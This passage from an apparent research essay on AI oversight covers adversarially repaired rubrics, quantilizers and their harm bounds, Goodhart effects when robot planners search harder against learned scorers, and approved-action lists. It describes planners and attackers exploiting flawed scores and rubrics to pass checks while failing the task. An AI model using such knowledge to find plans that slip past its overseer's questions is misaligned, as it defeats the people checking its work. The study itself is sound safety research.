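| Final MetaRubric rubric, kept fixed | 9.0 | 21.8 |
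| MetaRubric, changing during training | 13.0 | 26.4 |

The final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the full gain on the conversations and 20.7% on the X-rays, and it did worse than standard training. Fan and Yoon suggest that a model may learn less from requirements emphasized late in training if they are applied from the start. If so, changing the questions helps partly because of when the overseer asks them, and a larger fixed list could not reproduce that timing. These results don't show that the method can find a harm the overseer hasn't asked about, because its reviewer rejects any revision that adds a requirement.

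### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looked for criteria missing from a rubric before training began. They argue that rubrics revised during training adapt only to behavior the model has already produced. In their method, an attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but fails the task. A quality judge, without seeing the rubric or the score, checks that the fault is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision if the bad response loses points and a reviewer approves. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

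In one example, the rubric for a question about France checked only that the response named Paris as the capital. The attacker's response said Paris was in Asia and received full marks, so the repaired rubric also checked for that error.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better, counting how often a rubric gave that one the higher score. Rubrics written directly by a language model were right 70.1% of the time on average across nine sets of pairs. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and the rubrics that had been attacked and repaired reached 77.1%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote a passing response with no deliberate fault. The number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better questions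 rather than a longer list.

They then trained three small models on 2,000 user queries with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, some by tiny margins. All three models had their highest average scores with the repaired rubrics on medical conversations scored with physician-written criteria, which had played no part in writing the rubrics or training the models. The smallest model averaged 27.2, compared with 25.2 before training and 26.6 with the best competing rubrics. This is some evidence that the repairs improved the models' answers and not just their ability to satisfy the rubric.

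An overseer could attack a battery of questions in the same way, by rewarding one system for finding harmful plans that pass the battery and adding questions until the attacks fail. The attacker can only reveal harms that the quality judge recognizes, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric. More than half of their rubrics stopped changing early because three rounds had produced no accepted revision. Faults may have remained that the attacker failed to find.

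Once repaired, the rubric is also a fixed test, so its strength depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched compared with the planner. Training in these experiments sampled only about 24 responses per query (eight in each of three passes), not much more than an attacker can try in seven rounds. A planner that compares a million plans could find many that such an attacker would have missed.

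## Limiting how hard the planner searches

An overseer can also limit the search without changing the questions. In the worked example, comparing ten plans instead of a million cut the risk from 99.9% to 0.9%. Comparing fewer plans is the simplest limit, but a planner can also compare many without having to pick the best one.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* draws plans from a source that people trust, such as the plans a person would be likely to propose. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction f. With 1,000 plans and f = 1%, it picks one of the ten highest-scoring plans. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

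Let p(a) be the chance that the source proposes plan a, and let c(a) be the plan's unasked harm, which is zero or more. The top fraction f has a total probability of f, so picking only from it multiplies the probability of each plan there by 1/f and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. No plan's new probability Q(a) can exceed p(a)/f, so

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ p(a)c(a)/f = (1/f) × the source's expected harm.

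Because the argument doesn't depend on the score or the questions, it covers harms nobody has thought of, even if those harms are why a plan scores well.

The table applies quantilizers to the worked example, where one plan in 1,000 is harmful. The last column subtracts 100 points for each harm.

| Fraction f | Cap on the chance of harm | Actual chance of harm | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
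| 100% (no search) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.96% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 7.4% | 2.7 | −4.7 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 40% | 3.7 | −37 |

These figures stay the same however many plans the quantilizer compares. With a million plans and f = 1%, it picks from the best 10,000, and the risk is still about 7%.

Taking the best of 100 plans obeys the same 10% cap, since no plan is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as to appear in a single draw. But its average score is slightly lower, at about 2.6. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps harm within such a cap. A strategy that chose some plan with probability above p(a)/f could exceed the cap, because that plan might account for all the harm.

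The 1/f cap also applies to plans that hand the job to another AI. An agent that accepts any good enough plan might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would do well enough. A quantilizer will rarely build one if its source rarely proposes it.

### What the source has to be like

If 1% of the source's plans are harmful, a quantilizer with f = 1% caps the chance of choosing a harmful plan at 100%, which gives no protection. To rely on the cap, the overseer has to know that harm is rare in the source, including harm the overseer would not think to ask about.

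The cap also applies to harms alone, without subtracting benefits. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans do 100 points of unasked-for damage and another 1% do 100 points of unasked-for good. These effects cancel out on average in the source, but a quantilizer with f = 1% might pick only the damaging plans. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden effects can be much worse than the score suggests but only slightly better. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the source gives any guarantee.

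Repeated decisions weaken the cap further. If a quantilizer makes ten decisions in a row with f = 10%, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as under the source. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of decisions, as when one step locks a door and a later one starts a pump. If each decision does its own separate harm, the total stays within the 1/f cap.

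In practice, the source would probably be a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a related safeguard that developers already use for language models, which penalizes a model for moving away from an imitation of human text. They prove that if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian, the penalty does little to restrain an agent in an unprecedented situation, however safe the people it imitates are. Without data on how people act in that situation, the imitator gives some probability to things they would never do, and the agent can exploit this. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly.

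A quantilizer inherits this weakness. Perhaps no human guard would pump the air out of an occupied vault, but an imitator that has never encountered such a vault might give the plan a probability of 1 in 1,000. With f = 1%, the quantilizer could then choose it up to 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run the exact version.

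Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot that should have hopped forward earned points for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximize the flawed scores exploited them, and quantilizers did better than those agents in every game. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with f = 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

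### Harder search in robot planners

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when a planner searches harder with the same imperfect score. They used simulated robots, so they could compare the score with each robot's actual performance on its task, which they call the *true return*.

Their planner starts from a *cloned policy*, a controller trained to imitate recorded behavior, which serves as the trusted source. At each step, the planner makes 256 short plans by adding noise to what the cloned policy would do. A *scorer*, trained on people's choices between pairs of recorded movements, rates the plans. The planner averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It then carries out the first action of the averaged plan and starts again. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favor the highest-scoring plans. At very low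 temperatures, the planner in effect takes the highest-scoring of the 256.

| Task and training labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
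| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |

Harder search cut true return by up to 76%. The worst case was the drawer task with human labels, where the cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, while hard search opened it in none of its 20. Under hard search, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, did not reveal the problem, since the scorers stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. The planner never opened the drawer under hard search when it used the most accurate scorer. The labeller could not choose between the two movements in 55 of the 300 pairs, and further tests suggested that the planner needed the order of exactly those close pairs. A scorer's accuracy on old data is also a poor guide to how well it ranks the planner's own proposals. One drawer scorer got 88% of held-out comparisons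 right, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns.

Search helped a robot arm open a window at every label count tested. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, it also stopped hurting performance on the drawer task, but hard search still reduced the return on the plate task from 977 to 319. Part of the loss in the hopping task came from the planner, which looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. Performance dropped there even with a perfect scorer.

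### A bound on lost value

Bakshi and Bose also prove how far a planner's apparent gain can differ from its true gain. Take N proposed plans, and let eᵢ be the score of plan i minus its true value. Let wᵢ be N times the weight that the planner gives the plan, so that every wᵢ is 1 if there is no search. The gain is the weighted average minus the plain average, and therefore

apparent gain − true gain = the average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē),

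where ē is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most σ × s. Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, and s is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)², which measures how far the search has moved from the source. An error that all the plans share does no damage, because it doesn't change which plan looks best.

When the planner picks the best of N plans, one plan has w = N and the others have w = 0, so s = √(N − 1), or about 16 for N = 256. For a quantilizer, s = √(1/f − 1), or about 10 for f = 1%, no matter how many plans it compares.

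Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 100 plans scores about 2.5 points above average, and the bound allows an error of 1 point, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 1.5. The best of 10,000 scores about 3.9 points above average, but the bound allows an error of 10 points, so no gain is guaranteed. The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of plans, N, while the possible error grows with the square root of N.

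This leads to a stopping rule for a planner in which each plan's weight rises linearly with its score above some cutoff, with the temperature λ setting the slope. The planner should lower λ until λs = σ and then stop, because λs is the apparent gain per unit of distance from moving slightly further, and σ is the most that errors could subtract from that gain. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, the planner should not search at all. Bakshi and Bose prove that no other choice of weights has a better worst case.

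To estimate σ, a person ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the planner counts how often the scorer agrees. If the scorer agrees on 75 pairs, the estimate is about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the scores. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner does not search.

When the rankings came from the true returns, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same scorers succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. But running the cloned policy without a planner would have kept all of its return, so on these tasks the rule only reduced the loss from searching. The rule beat the cloned policy at hopping, 539 to 502, and gave up part of the available gain on the window.

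The rule can't detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs. When one researcher both labeled the scorer's training data and ranked the pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. It also succeeded in all 10 after a correction for the many pairs that the first researcher had called ties.

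Collecting new labels on the planner's own behavior helped most. Replacing half of the 500 drawer labels with such labels raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. These results come from small scorers in simulation, with two human labellers and mostly ten runs per setting.

### Reading the error as unasked harm

An honest reporter makes no errors of this kind, but the bound still applies if e stands for the points lost to effects nobody asked about. In the worked example, where each harm loses 100 points, σ is about 3.2 points. For the best of 100 plans, the bound allows a loss of about 31 points, but the expected loss is about 6, and the quantilizer argument already limits it to 10. The σ × s bound is therefore rather loose for rare harms. Its advantage is that it also holds when unasked effects can be good as well as bad.

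The stopping rule transfers less well, because σ is hard to estimate when harms are rare. Most of the robots' plans had some error, so 100 pairs provided a lot of information. In the worked example, 100 pairs contain 200 plans, and there is an 82% chance that none is harmful. If none is, the ranking agrees perfectly with the score, the estimate of σ is zero, and the rule does not limit the planner's search. Even if one harmful plan appears and puts one pair in the wrong order, the estimate is only about 0.03, because the ranking records that the plan is worse but not that it is 100 points worse.

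The person who ranks the pairs must also recognize harms that the battery missed. If the person who wrote the questions does the ranking, they will probably miss the same harms, much as the first researcher's rankings failed to expose the drawer scorer's bias. Someone with a different background would be a better choice.

The distance s, like N, also leaves out any selection that happened while developers trained the planner to pass the battery.

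The overseer has one advantage over the robot's designers, who may need thousands of labels to fix a scorer's mistakes. Once the overseer asks whether the guard will survive, the guard's death stops contributing to σ for every plan.

### Approved plans and banned plans

An overseer can also restrict the planner by changing which plans it may consider. Most questions in a battery rule out certain plans and allow everything else. The overseer could instead allow only approved kinds of plan.

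*Conservative concept*, an article on teaching an AI narrow categories, gives the example of an AI that has to make a safe burrito. Banning one poison at a time leads to the nearest unblocked strategy again, since an AI that has learned to avoid botulinum toxin may still use ricin. The alternative is to show the AI a few good burritos and have it learn a simple category that covers them and as little else as possible. The developers then don't have to think of any poison, as long as the examples contain none.

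A conservative planner would also prefer methods that resemble plans people have already approved. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than build tiny machines to assemble one. If an unusual step has large advantages, the planner can flag it for a person to check. For the SmartVault, the overseer might approve locking doors, sounding alarms and calling the police. This would exclude pumping out the air or releasing nitrogen, even if nobody had thought of either.

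A list of approved actions is safer than a list of bans when the overseer forgets something, because a forgotten ban lets a harmful plan through, whereas a forgotten approval usually only rules out a useful one. But approved actions can still do harm in combination or in the wrong circumstances, such as locking every door during a fire. Twenty approved actions allow about ten trillion ten-step plans, too many for anyone to examine more than a tiny share. *Conservative concept* acknowledges that a strong search might find dangerous examples even within a simple, narrow category. The list reduces the number of harmful plans a search can find, but the overseer still needs the battery of questions to check the plans that remain.

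### What weaker search gives up

People want a powerful planner because it might find plans they wouldn't, and limiting its search makes it less likely to find them. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizing reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks.

The inequality that limits harm also limits how often a quantilizer can succeed. If one plan in ten from the source would work, a quantilizer with f = 10% can succeed every time, while harms that occur in one of every 1,000 source plans occur at most 1% of the time. If only one plan in a million would work, a quantilizer with f = 1% succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. Reliable success would require an f of about one in a million, which is too small for the inequality to usefully limit harm. The risk would then depend on how many of the *working* plans are harmful, which people disagree about for very ambitious goals such as curing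 cancer. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks for which plans from the source already work fairly often.

The planner could also discard the very highest-scoring plans. In the worked example, leaving out plans that score above 3 would reduce the risk with f = 1% from 7.4% to about 3%. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* thought this approach would work if most disasters came from plans in the top 0.01% and a plan at the 99th percentile was good enough, as it might be for stacking blocks. The best cutoff can be sensitive to small mistakes about how the scores and errors are distributed.

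How much performance an overseer gives up by refusing to search depends on the task. In the robot experiments, the cloned policy without search achieved 42% of what hard search with a perfect scorer achieved at running, 82% on the drawer task and 98% on the plate task.

A limited amount of search is often better than either none or an unlimited amount. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information designers can give about what they want, some objective within that limit, pursued with the right amount of optimization, does better than acting without any information. The proof assumes only that some of the default policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't show how to find the right amount. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for calculating it, but the method first requires a sample of true rewards. An overseer who could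 supply rewards that account for harms the questions don't cover would have little need for the battery of questions.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to keep the benefits of a long search by changing the score instead. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N grew. Accuracy kept rising when the score included a penalty based on pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst where evidence is thin. Such a penalty could help with harmful plans that look unusual, such as pumping the air out of a vault. It would do little about a plan for a factory to dump its waste in the river, because many factories have done that before.
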